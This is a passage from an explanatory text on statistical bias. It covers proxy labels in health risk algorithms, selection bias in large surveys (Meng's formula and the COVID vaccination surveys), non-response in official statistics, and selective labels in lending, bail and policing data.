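Costs also vary for reasons unrelated to need, such as where a patient goes for treatment, and this probably widened the gap between Black and White patients with the same score. When a score is a noisy signal of illness, people from a sicker group will tend to be sicker than others with the same score. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. Part of the one-condition gap at the 97th percentile might therefore have existed even if the hospital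 had spent the same on equally sick patients.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trace the bias to the choice of label. The developers mistakenly used cost as a measure of need. The bills were correct, so an audit of the records would have found no errors. Using cost seemed reasonable, since sicker patients do cost more on average and the program was partly meant to save money. It was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

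To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and inputs but a different label for each. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
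| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of the patients selected by the model that predicted chronic conditions as of those selected by the model that predicted total costs. The three models were fairly similar in accuracy by the usual measures, so a developer comparing them on those measures would have had little reason to notice how the choice of model affected who got into the program.

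Doctors made the final decision for most patients, but they seem to have done little to correct for a bad score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

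The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health, which was also used to measure the bias. But the result shows that developers can remove most of a large bias by changing the label, without new patients or a new type of model. Obermeyer told Scientific American that the team was working with the manufacturer to address the problem.

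A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it misses conditions that nobody has diagnosed. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares two models that choose which 10% of people should have a blood test for diabetes. One was trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on measured blood sugar. The first model found 32% of the non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, and the second found 89%. Both models found the same share of the white participants with unrecorded diabetes.

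The gain came from testing far more non-white people. Out of 1,000 non-white participants without a diagnosis, about 26 had blood sugar in the diabetic range. The model trained on recorded diagnoses would select 260 of the 1,000 for testing, including about 8 of the 26, while the model trained on blood tests would select 740, including about 23 of the 26. With either model, about 3% of the tests would find diabetes, hardly more than the 2.6% expected from choosing non-white participants at random. Training on blood tests directed more testing to a group in which undiagnosed diabetes was nearly four times as common, but it did little to identify which members of that group had it.

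Even a perfect measure of illness would not show how much each patient would benefit from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will gain the most, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those who would gain the most is a question of cause and effect. Similarly, predicting which students are at risk helps them only if the school can then do something useful for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout prediction system, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. It also cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, which found that advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

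### Cost-based scores since 2019

New York's financial and health departments responded to the study immediately, writing to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, on October 25, 2019, to ask it to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (2019).

In 2024 a federal rule prohibited health care providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule doesn't cover tools for administration or billing (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but its other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

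Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, still uses cost as the label in a much larger system, the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score. The score predicts a person's spending over the next year from age, sex and diagnoses, and programs use it to adjust payments or quality ratings for at least 65 million Americans. *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score* (Parikh, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the score's predictions with what happened to 4.2 million people in 2019.

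The score overestimated spending on rural patients. The error was largest for those also on Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, who were predicted to cost an average of $12,810 but cost $11,599. Parikh and colleagues then used the same diagnosis categories, with age and sex, to predict deaths. Among rural patients, 17% more people died than predicted, while among urban patients 4% fewer did. So if Medicare made the spending forecast more accurate, it would lower the scores of rural patients even though they die more often than predicted from their diagnoses.

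Deaths aren't a perfect measure of care need either. Someone can die because the nearest emergency room is a long drive away, even if they were no sicker than a patient in the city. Rural patients may also have conditions that no doctor has recorded, which the model for deaths can't account for. The data are from 2018 and 2019, and Medicare has since introduced a newer version of the score, which still predicts spending.

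Researchers disagree about what to change. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, kept cost as the label and built a model called Franklin to predict it more accurately from the same data. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) changes the formula so that spending on minority groups meets targets it defines as fair. Under the standard formula, predicted spending on American Indian and Alaska Native patients was $448 per person below actual spending. The revised formula goes beyond matching past bills, which matters if those bills were too low.

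*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a way to compare labels before anyone builds a model. Its metric, AEquity, is based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not significantly when the label was the number of chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed between the two groups with every label. The metric can therefore help a developer choose between labels, but it does not show that a label is unbiased.

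### A proxy that drifted

The gap between cost and need existed before anyone built a model, but a proxy can also start out accurate and get worse. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from people's searches. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on doctor visits for flu-like illness from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Search data for the 45 terms they kept closely matched the CDC's figures and were available a week or two earlier.

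David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google's search-based estimates of flu had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google had compared so many search terms with so few data points on flu that some terms were bound to match by coincidence. The developers had already removed searches about high school basketball, whose season is also in winter. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Lazer and colleagues thought such changes had probably led more people to search for flu terms whether or not they were sick. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Researchers could see the drift by comparing the estimates with the CDC's own count, which is a good reason to keep a slow measurement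 after a faster proxy becomes available.

### Isn't every measure a stand-in?

One could object that these criticisms would rule out every measure if any gap between a proxy and its construct were enough to reject one. A thermometer measures temperature by the expansion of a liquid, and a blood test for diabetes measures sugar attached to red blood cells. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) follows Jacobs and Wallach in calling measurement bias inevitable.

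But gaps differ in what they do. The same paper considers measurement bias especially problematic when it tilts labels against a vulnerable group. Let a proxy equal the construct plus an error. The difference between two groups' averages on the proxy is then

true difference + difference in average error

If a proxy's average error is the same in two groups, the error cancels out and the comparison between them is sound, even if every individual value is wrong. In the hospital's data the errors did not cancel out, because equally sick Black and White patients differed by $1,801 in annual cost. A proxy's usefulness therefore depends on whether its error is related to the groups people want to compare or the decision they want to make.

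Whether a measure is good enough can depend on the decision it is used for, even when no group is at a disadvantage. Teacher scores can be good enough for comparing two training programs with a thousand teachers each but too noisy for deciding whether to fire one teacher. The cost forecast that misled the hospital about its patients' needs would have served its finance department well, because that department needs to predict costs.

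In practice, this answer to the objection depends on somebody thinking of the right groups to compare. A score that treats Black and White patients alike may still be wrong about rural patients. The comparison also requires another measure of the construct. That measure will be a proxy too, but it can still help if its errors have a different source. Blood pressure readings don't depend on billing, so when they also show that Black patients are sicker at the same score, differences in billing can't easily explain the result. A second measure with the same flaw doesn't help. Jacobs and Wallach warn that risk scores which all use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree with one another, however many crimes go without an arrest. The comparison also leaves out people who never see a doctor, because they have no bills, diagnoses or blood pressure readings.

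## Why does a huge dataset not make up for missing people?

Making a survey larger reduces random error, but not the bias that arises when some groups are less likely to answer. A poll of 1,000 adults may include only a few dozen who distrust the government, while a survey of 250,000 will include thousands. But if vaccinated people are twice as likely as unvaccinated people to answer, they will make up too large a share of the answers in both surveys. The published margin of error usually doesn't include this selection bias.

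### An exact formula for the error

An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. The records can still be misleading, because the 20% they leave out may differ from everyone else. US wage records, for instance, cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula for the difference between a dataset's average and the average of the whole population.

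Suppose a population has N people, and n of them are in the dataset. Each person has a value Y, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated, and an indicator R, which is 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. It doesn't matter how people got into the dataset, whether by answering a survey or through someone else's decision, such as an arrest.

Let "mean" stand for an average over the whole population. Multiplying Y by R keeps the values of people in the dataset and turns all others into zeros, so the dataset's own average is mean(RY) / mean(R). Its error is therefore

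mean(RY) / mean(R) − mean(Y) = [mean(RY) − mean(R) × mean(Y)] / mean(R)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance between R and Y. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the dataset and negative if they are less likely. A covariance equals the correlation between two variables multiplied by their standard deviations, which measure how much each one varies. Let f = n/N be the share of the population in the dataset. Then mean(R) is f, and because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With σ for the standard deviation of Y, this gives

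error = corr(R, Y) × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f

which simplifies to

error = corr(R, Y) × √((N − n)/n) × σ

A population of ten is enough to check the formula. Suppose five of the ten are vaccinated, and a survey reaches four people, three of them vaccinated. The vaccination rate in the survey is 75% instead of 50%, an error of 0.25. Let R be 1 for people the survey reaches and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for everyone else. Then mean(RY) is 0.3, mean(R) is 0.4 and mean(Y) is 0.5, so the covariance of R and Y is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing it by mean(R) gives the error of 0.25. The three factors are the correlation between R and Y (about 0.41), the square root of the number of people missed divided by the number reached (about 1.22), and the standard deviation of Y (0.5). Their product is also 0.25.

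Meng calls corr(R, Y) the *data defect correlation* and treats it as the measure of data quality. It measures how strongly being in the dataset is related to the value of Y. The second factor reflects the quantity of data. It depends on n relative to N, so 250,000 people are a lot of data about a small city but very little about the United States. It is zero if the dataset includes everyone. The third factor, σ, is the difficulty of the problem. If everybody had the same value, one person would be enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when half the population would answer yes.

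The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, whether or not the sample was random. But it assumes that the recorded values are true and that real people supplied them. The second assumption is less certain now that AI programs can fake survey answers.

### What a correlation of 0.01 can do

In a survey of 250,000 out of about 255 million American adults, the second factor is √(254,750,000 / 250,000), or about 32. If roughly half of all adults are vaccinated, σ is close to 0.5. For the survey to put the vaccination rate 17 percentage points too high, the correlation must be 0.17 / (32 × 0.5), or about 0.011, which would hardly seem worth mentioning in most research.

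The correlation between being vaccinated and being in the survey is small because the survey includes hardly anyone. If half of adults are vaccinated but 67% of respondents are, the survey includes about 1.3 of every 1,000 vaccinated adults and about 0.65 of every 1,000 unvaccinated adults. Vaccinated people are twice as likely to take part, but about 99.9% of each group doesn't, so knowing whether someone is vaccinated barely helps in guessing whether that person is in the survey.

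One way to express the damage is the *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would typically be as far off. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to 0.17 gives m = 0.25 / 0.0289, or about nine. In terms of the correlation, the formula is approximately

effective sample size = n/(N − n) × 1/corr(R, Y)²

The 250,000 answers estimate the national rate about as accurately as the answers of nine people picked at random. But the usual margin of error for 250,000 answers is about 0.2 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

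Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation extremely close to zero. The correlation's typical size is then 1/√(N − 1), which for 255 million people is about 0.00006. The survey's correlation is about 170 times as large, which makes its error about 170 times the typical error of a random sample of 250,000. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup has been stirred. Without random sampling, the population's size matters. For a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations.

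The second factor in the formula shrinks as n grows, but more respondents reduce the error only to the extent that the correlation doesn't grow at the same time. If the survey expanded to 2.5 million people and the vaccinated were still twice as likely to answer, its estimate would still be 67%, because the second factor would fall from 32 to 10 while the correlation would rise from 0.011 to 0.034.

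Even a dataset that covers half the population may not be enough. Suppose half of all people have some characteristic, and a dataset includes 52.5% of those who have it and 47.5% of those who don't. The correlation between having the characteristic and being in the dataset is 0.05. The dataset overestimates the share of people with the characteristic by 2.5 percentage points, and a random sample of 400 would typically be as accurate. For American voters in 2016, such a dataset would contain about 115 million people. With the same correlation, the agency's 80% dataset would be as accurate as a random sample of about 1,600. A truly random 5% sample of a large country would be far more accurate, but in a real survey, some people refuse to answer.

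Researchers cannot calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1. They also need an independent measurement of the same quantity, such as the election result for a political poll. Using a large academic survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million eligible voters would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

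Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with the same survey series, which had 60,000 respondents. The survey's organizers had picked respondents who resembled the adult population in traits such as gender and race, but the sample still understated support for Trump before they applied their final weights, which use the election result. The average correlation across states was −0.0030 among people who had voted or seemed likely to, and −0.0044 among all respondents. By the latter figure, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as informative as a random sample of 19 people, and the 88 in Wyoming as one of 17. Chooi also used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction works only while Trump voters remain about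 as reluctant to answer as they were in 2016.

### Three surveys of one vaccination campaign

The survey that was 17 points too high was one of three real online surveys that asked American adults in 2021 whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them with the CDC's vaccination counts from every state, which gave researchers a rare reference figure. None of the surveys used the CDC's count to adjust its results.

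| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 per round | About 1,000 per round |
| Who could be invited | Active Facebook users | Households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or cell phone number, about 81% of those on its list | Members of a standing panel, recruited by mail from a list of postal addresses |
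| Invited people who took part | 1% | 6–8% | 50% |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state and some other Facebook data | Age, sex, state, education, race and household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, metropolitan area, income and, in some rounds, party |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The errors had been only a few points in January, but they grew as the vaccination campaign went on. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while those of Household Pulse almost never did. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart, but its effective sample size in April was below ten.

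The CDC's count could also have been wrong, since states reported some vaccinations late. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations assuming the count was off by 5% or 10% of its value in either direction. They chose this range after checking how much the figure for a given day rose as late reports came in. In mid-May the CDC's figure was about 60%, so a 10% error would put the true rate as high as 66%. Even then, the Facebook survey would be 11 points too high and Household Pulse 8 points too high. They acknowledge that these checks could have missed a deeper fault in the reporting system.

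Part of the Facebook survey's error came from education, which its weights did not adjust for. In late March, people with no education beyond high school were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted sample. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In Household Pulse, 39% of them had received a dose, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. Applying Household Pulse's vaccination rates to the Facebook survey's mix of education levels gives an overall rate of 49.6%, compared with 46.5% using the population's mix. By this rough calculation, education accounts for about 3 of the 11 percentage points by which the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination at the time.

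Household Pulse weighted its responses for education and race, but its estimates were still far off. Weighting counts each respondent from an underrepresented group more heavily, which works only if the members who answered resemble those who didn't. A person without a degree who answers a text message from the Census Bureau may well trust the government more than one who ignores it, and may also be more likely to get vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political views and living in a rural area both contributed to the error. Household Pulse couldn't adjust for political party because census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it.

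Careful recruitment seems to have mattered at least as much. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Ipsos also provided tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. Only 21 people in that round were in this group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

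Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. But an organization running a small survey can put more effort into each person it invites, and the wider margin of error makes overconfidence less likely.

### The designers' reply

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the Facebook survey, and two of its members replied to an earlier version of the paper. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, agree that the survey overestimated vaccination and that size doesn't guarantee accuracy. But they object to judging it by the national rate, which it was never meant to measure. The group began it in April 2020 to detect local outbreaks within days, and needed tens of thousands of answers a day to follow individual cities and counties. A steady bias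 does little harm for that purpose, because a sudden jump will still stand out even if a county's figure is always 5 points too high. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community was strongly correlated with states' official case counts.

A government might also use the survey to compare places, for example to find the states with the lowest vaccination rates and send help there. The earlier version of the paper put the survey's effective sample size at 20, but a random sample of 20 people couldn't include one person from each state. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of different sizes and checked how well each would reproduce the CDC's ranking of the states. To rank them as well as the Facebook survey did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on March 27, 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

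The survey still ranked the states poorly in March. Bradley and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute this to the difficulty of ranking states when most adults weren't yet eligible and the states' rates were close together. By early May the rates had spread out and the correlation had reached about 0.8, even though the survey's error in the national rate had grown.

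That growing error doesn't necessarily mean the survey was getting worse. In an example that Reinhart and Tibshirani use, half the population answers 2% of invitations. The other half answers only 0.5% and is half as likely to be vaccinated. The survey's estimate is therefore always 1.2 times the true rate. When 15% of adults are vaccinated, the estimate is 18%, and when 60% are vaccinated, it is 72%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 12, and the data defect correlation also grows, although nobody has become more or less willing to answer.

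The example also weakens the case for using the survey to track trends. The true rate rises by 45 points, but the survey shows a rise of 54, because its bias grows with the rate and so doesn't cancel out when two dates are compared. Bradley and colleagues found this error in both large surveys, which exaggerated how fast vaccination was increasing.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that the data defect correlation mixes selection with misreporting. Suppose half of a population is vaccinated, and an interviewer questions a perfect random sample but is so intimidating that everybody claims to be vaccinated. The correlation calculated from the error would be large, even though the selection was flawless. Something milder could have happened in 2021, because the surveys worded their questions differently. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos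 asked whether they personally knew anyone who had, and "Yes, I have received the vaccine" was one of the possible answers. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated may have found it easier to be honest when they could choose "Yes, someone else". Reinhart and Tibshirani present this only as a possibility, because nobody had directly tested the two wordings on the same population.

Bradley and colleagues accept that their correlation includes misreporting and describe it as a more general index of data quality. The objection doesn't change their effective sample size for the national rate, which depends on the size of the error and not its cause. The cause does matter for fixing the problem, since better recruitment doesn't correct false answers. Bradley and colleagues are right that the Facebook survey was a very poor guide to the national vaccination rate and that its margin of error did not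 reflect this. Reinhart and Tibshirani are also right that the survey could still be informative about differences between states, and that the correlation is a poor overall measure of a survey's usefulness. Both sides needed the CDC's count to make their case, but no such count exists for most survey questions, such as how many people are hesitant about a vaccine.

### The same survey in India

Facebook users in many other countries received a version of the survey. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared the Indian version, which had about 25,000 responses a week, with a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week by the polling organization CVoter. It checked both against the Indian government's vaccination records. Between May and September 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccination rate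 by an average of 37 percentage points, and the CVoter survey by 14. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the CVoter survey.

Only about 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and about three quarters of those were men. Even after weighting, 66% of the survey's respondents were men, compared with 52% of adults, and 74% had been to college, compared with 13%. CVoter's weighted sample closely matched the census in age, gender, education and the share living in cities. CVoter also chose people by random sampling, and its response rate was 55%, slightly higher than Axios-Ipsos's. Its estimate was still 14 points off, which suggests that the people who answered differed from those who didn't in ways the weights couldn't capture, though misreporting may have contributed here too.

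The median data defect correlation was smaller in India than in the United States (0.0040 compared with 0.0079), but India's average error was about three times as large. The Indian survey reached a much smaller share of its population, so the second factor in Meng's formula was much larger. The Indian survey would therefore have seemed better if the two were compared by correlation alone.

Yang and colleagues then tested the claim that biased surveys can still measure change. For the American survey, the median error was 12.8 points for the vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. The median effective sample size was 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the change. This strongly supports Reinhart and Tibshirani, but an error of 0.7 points is still about a fifth of a typical weekly increase, since the CDC's figure was rising by roughly 3.4 points a week.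 The survey also measured the gap between women and men more accurately than the overall rate. Women were ahead in both sources, by a median of 7 points according to the CDC and 5 points according to the survey.

### When fewer people answer official surveys

The household survey behind the US unemployment rate chooses homes at random, which removes one source of selection bias, but people can still decline to answer. The response rate was 90% in 2013 and 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than missing data* (2026). By September 2025 it was 69%, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026). It fell to 64% in November, after that autumn's government shutdown, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*. The response rate for the separate survey of employers, which provides the monthly figures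 for new jobs, fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025.

One effect is a loss of precision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates that each respondent to the household survey now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. The BLS used to require the survey to be precise enough to distinguish a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate from chance. In April 2025, it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points because it expected to have trouble meeting the old one.

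Bias is harder to predict. For any survey that starts with a random sample, the error from non-response is

share who don't answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

If people who answer the survey and people who don't have the same unemployment rate, non-response causes no error, however many people refuse. If the rate is 4% among people who answer and 5% among people who don't, the official figure will be 0.13 percentage points too low with a response rate of 87% and 0.31 points too low with a rate of 69%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore warns that response rates are a poor guide to non-response bias.

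A high response rate limits how much error missing people can cause. Suppose half the population has some characteristic, and everyone who refuses to answer lacks it. With 90% responding, the survey would show 56% instead of 50%. With 69% responding, it would show 72%. Real surveys are unlikely to come close to this worst case, but the decline in response rates since 2013 has made much larger errors possible.

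Researchers have found that refusals have so far biased some statistics more than others. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott (2022), in *How Does the Dramatic Rise of CPS Nonresponse Impact Labor Market Indicators?*, studied households that answered the household survey in some months but not others. They used answers from nearby months to estimate what these households would have reported in the months they missed. They found that rising refusals had made the share of people working or looking for work seem lower than it was, but had little effect on the unemployment rate. GAO also reports that studies found only limited bias in the unemployment rate. None of those studies covered the years after 2021, when response rates continued to fall.

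Non-response has biased income figures more. The Census Bureau can link the household survey to tax data, which include many people who didn't respond. Its paper *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) reports that non-response has raised income statistics by 2% to 3% since 2020 and lowered the official poverty rate by 0.3 to 0.5 points. It had no significant effect on the poverty rate in the three years before the pandemic. The same survey can therefore be noticeably biased for income but nearly unbiased for unemployment, because its refusals are related to income and hardly at all to unemployment.

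The BLS can check its employer survey against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. After comparing the two, it lowered its estimate of employment in March 2025 by 0.5%. This correction doesn't show how much of the error came from non-response, because some may have come from the model the BLS uses to estimate jobs gained and lost as businesses open and close. According to GAO, the BLS has estimated the contribution of non-response every year but hasn't published the results, because it had trouble matching the records to the survey.

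Response rates have fallen more severely in the United Kingdom. The Labour Force Survey's rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. The Office for National Statistics has since worked to bring respondents back. In January 2026 it reported that the number of people answering the first of the survey's five interview rounds was very close to its pre-pandemic level, but the respondents were still less representative than before the pandemic.

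## What happens when past decisions determine what is recorded?

In many administrative datasets, an official's decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if a loan officer approved it, and a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if a judge released the defendant. Decisions about where to look also affect what is recorded. Police find more drug offenses on the streets they patrol, then use records of those offenses to help decide where to patrol next.

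### Outcomes that nobody could see

Suppose 200 people without a steady job apply for a small loan. The loan officer talks to all of them and approves the 40 who seem most reliable, and 36 of the 40 repay. Half of the other 160 would also have repaid. If everyone had been approved, 116 of the 200 would have repaid, or 58%, but the lender's records show a repayment rate of 90%. Nobody entered the officer's impressions in the database, so a model trained on it will predict that nine in ten such applicants repay. A lender who then approves them all will lose a lot of money, even though every record is correct.

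*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes datasets in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. The label is missing for everyone the decision-maker turned down, and those people usually differ from the others in ways that aren't in the data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company could check the model against repayment data when it would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, but not when it would have approved someone they had refused, because no loan had been made.

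One standard remedy gives extra weight to people with known outcomes who resemble those whose outcomes are missing, much as pollsters do. It works only if everyone had some chance of having their outcome recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is unrealistic when experts make the decisions, since judges may release practically nobody with a certain kind of criminal record. It proposes filling some of the gaps by assuming a bad outcome in cases that experts consistently refuse. That may be reasonable if the experts are right, but any prejudice they all share would enter the data as fact.

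*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows how selective labels can lead a model to favor the group that the people who produced its data were prejudiced against. Police officers might search White drivers only if they are at least 50% sure of finding something illegal, but search Black drivers if they are 20% sure. If the two groups are otherwise alike, searches of Black drivers will find less on average, and a model trained on the results will rate Black drivers as lower risk. In the paper's baseline model, stronger prejudice against a group produces an algorithm that favors that group more. This reversal depends on what the algorithm is trained to predict. An algorithm that predicts whom officers will search would learn their bias directly, and so would one that predicts the number of illegal finds per neighborhood, because more searches produce more finds.

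### Lenient judges and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method they call *contraction*, which tests a model without guessing the missing outcomes. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Judge A releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them miss their court date. Judge B is stricter and releases 80 out of 100, of whom 15 miss theirs. Researchers use a model to rank the 90 people A released by their predicted risk of missing court, then remove the ten with the highest risk. If six of those ten missed their court date, 12 of the remaining 80 did. At B's release rate, using the model would therefore have led to 12 missed court dates instead of 15. Researchers know all 80 outcomes because A released these people.

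Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges in this way to study bail decisions in New York City. Their best-known results come from a simulation in which an algorithm chose whom to release. The algorithm cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

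Contraction can only test models that are stricter than the most lenient judge. It can't show what would have happened if the ten people whom even Judge A jailed had been released. A may have had good reasons for jailing them that weren't in the file, so the test measures how well the model does after A has screened the defendants. To simulate releasing people whom all the judges would have jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about how those people would behave, and they tried several. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. It treats the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, which affects whether defendants are released but has no other effect on how they behave. It then uses this to work out when the data are enough to recover the missing outcomes.

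The judges might also have wanted something other than what the algorithm predicts. New York's bail law reduces this problem because it limits judges to a narrow question about risk, whereas sentencing can also reflect how serious the crime was. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where these mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether it should decide all cases depended on how one weighs crime against jailing people.

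### A trial with real judges

A randomized trial can avoid part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release a defendant on a signature alone or require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history.

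There are two possible mistakes: releasing someone on a signature who then misses court, and demanding cash from someone who would have come anyway. Let m be the share of all defendants who were released on a signature and missed court, b the share who got cash bail, and p the unknown share who would miss court if the judge released everyone on a signature. Among those with cash bail, p − m would have missed court, so b − (p − m) got it needlessly. The total share of mistakes is

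m + b − (p − m) = 2m + b − p

Nobody knows p. But chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so p should be about the same for cases with and without one, and it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The trial can therefore show whether the recommendations reduced mistakes, but not how many mistakes the judges made.

The recommendations didn't reduce them significantly. Judges demanded cash bail in 25.2% of the 943 cases without a recommendation and 25.6% of the 948 cases with one. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, both for missed court dates and for new violent crimes, mainly because the score was too harsh.

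The missing outcomes mattered less for that comparison than they could have, because the score was usually stricter than the judge when the two disagreed. In 20.7% of the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the judge released the defendant on a signature but the score would have called for cash, and these defendants' behavior is known. The judge required cash when the score would not have called for it in only 9.4% of those cases. If the score had been more lenient than the judges, most of the disagreements would have been over people whose outcomes nobody saw.

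The trial tested a simple checklist in one county, so it doesn't contradict the New York simulation, which used a more flexible model. But it shows that simulated gains need to be tested in court. Newer statistical methods haven't removed the underlying limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values when judges see information that isn't in the file. Getting a single value requires assuming that released and jailed people with the same file are alike, and that everyone had a real chance of release.

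### Two districts with equal crime

A police department's decisions can also shape the records used to judge them. Suppose a north and a south district each have 100 offenses a year, and residents report none of them. The department sends 60 patrols to the north and 40 to the south, and each patrol discovers one offense. The records then show 60 offenses in the north and 40 in the south, so the department seems to have divided its patrols correctly. If it bases each year's patrols on the previous year's records, the split will stay at 60 to 40. Dividing recorded offenses by patrols would reveal no difference between the districts, since each has one offense per patrol.

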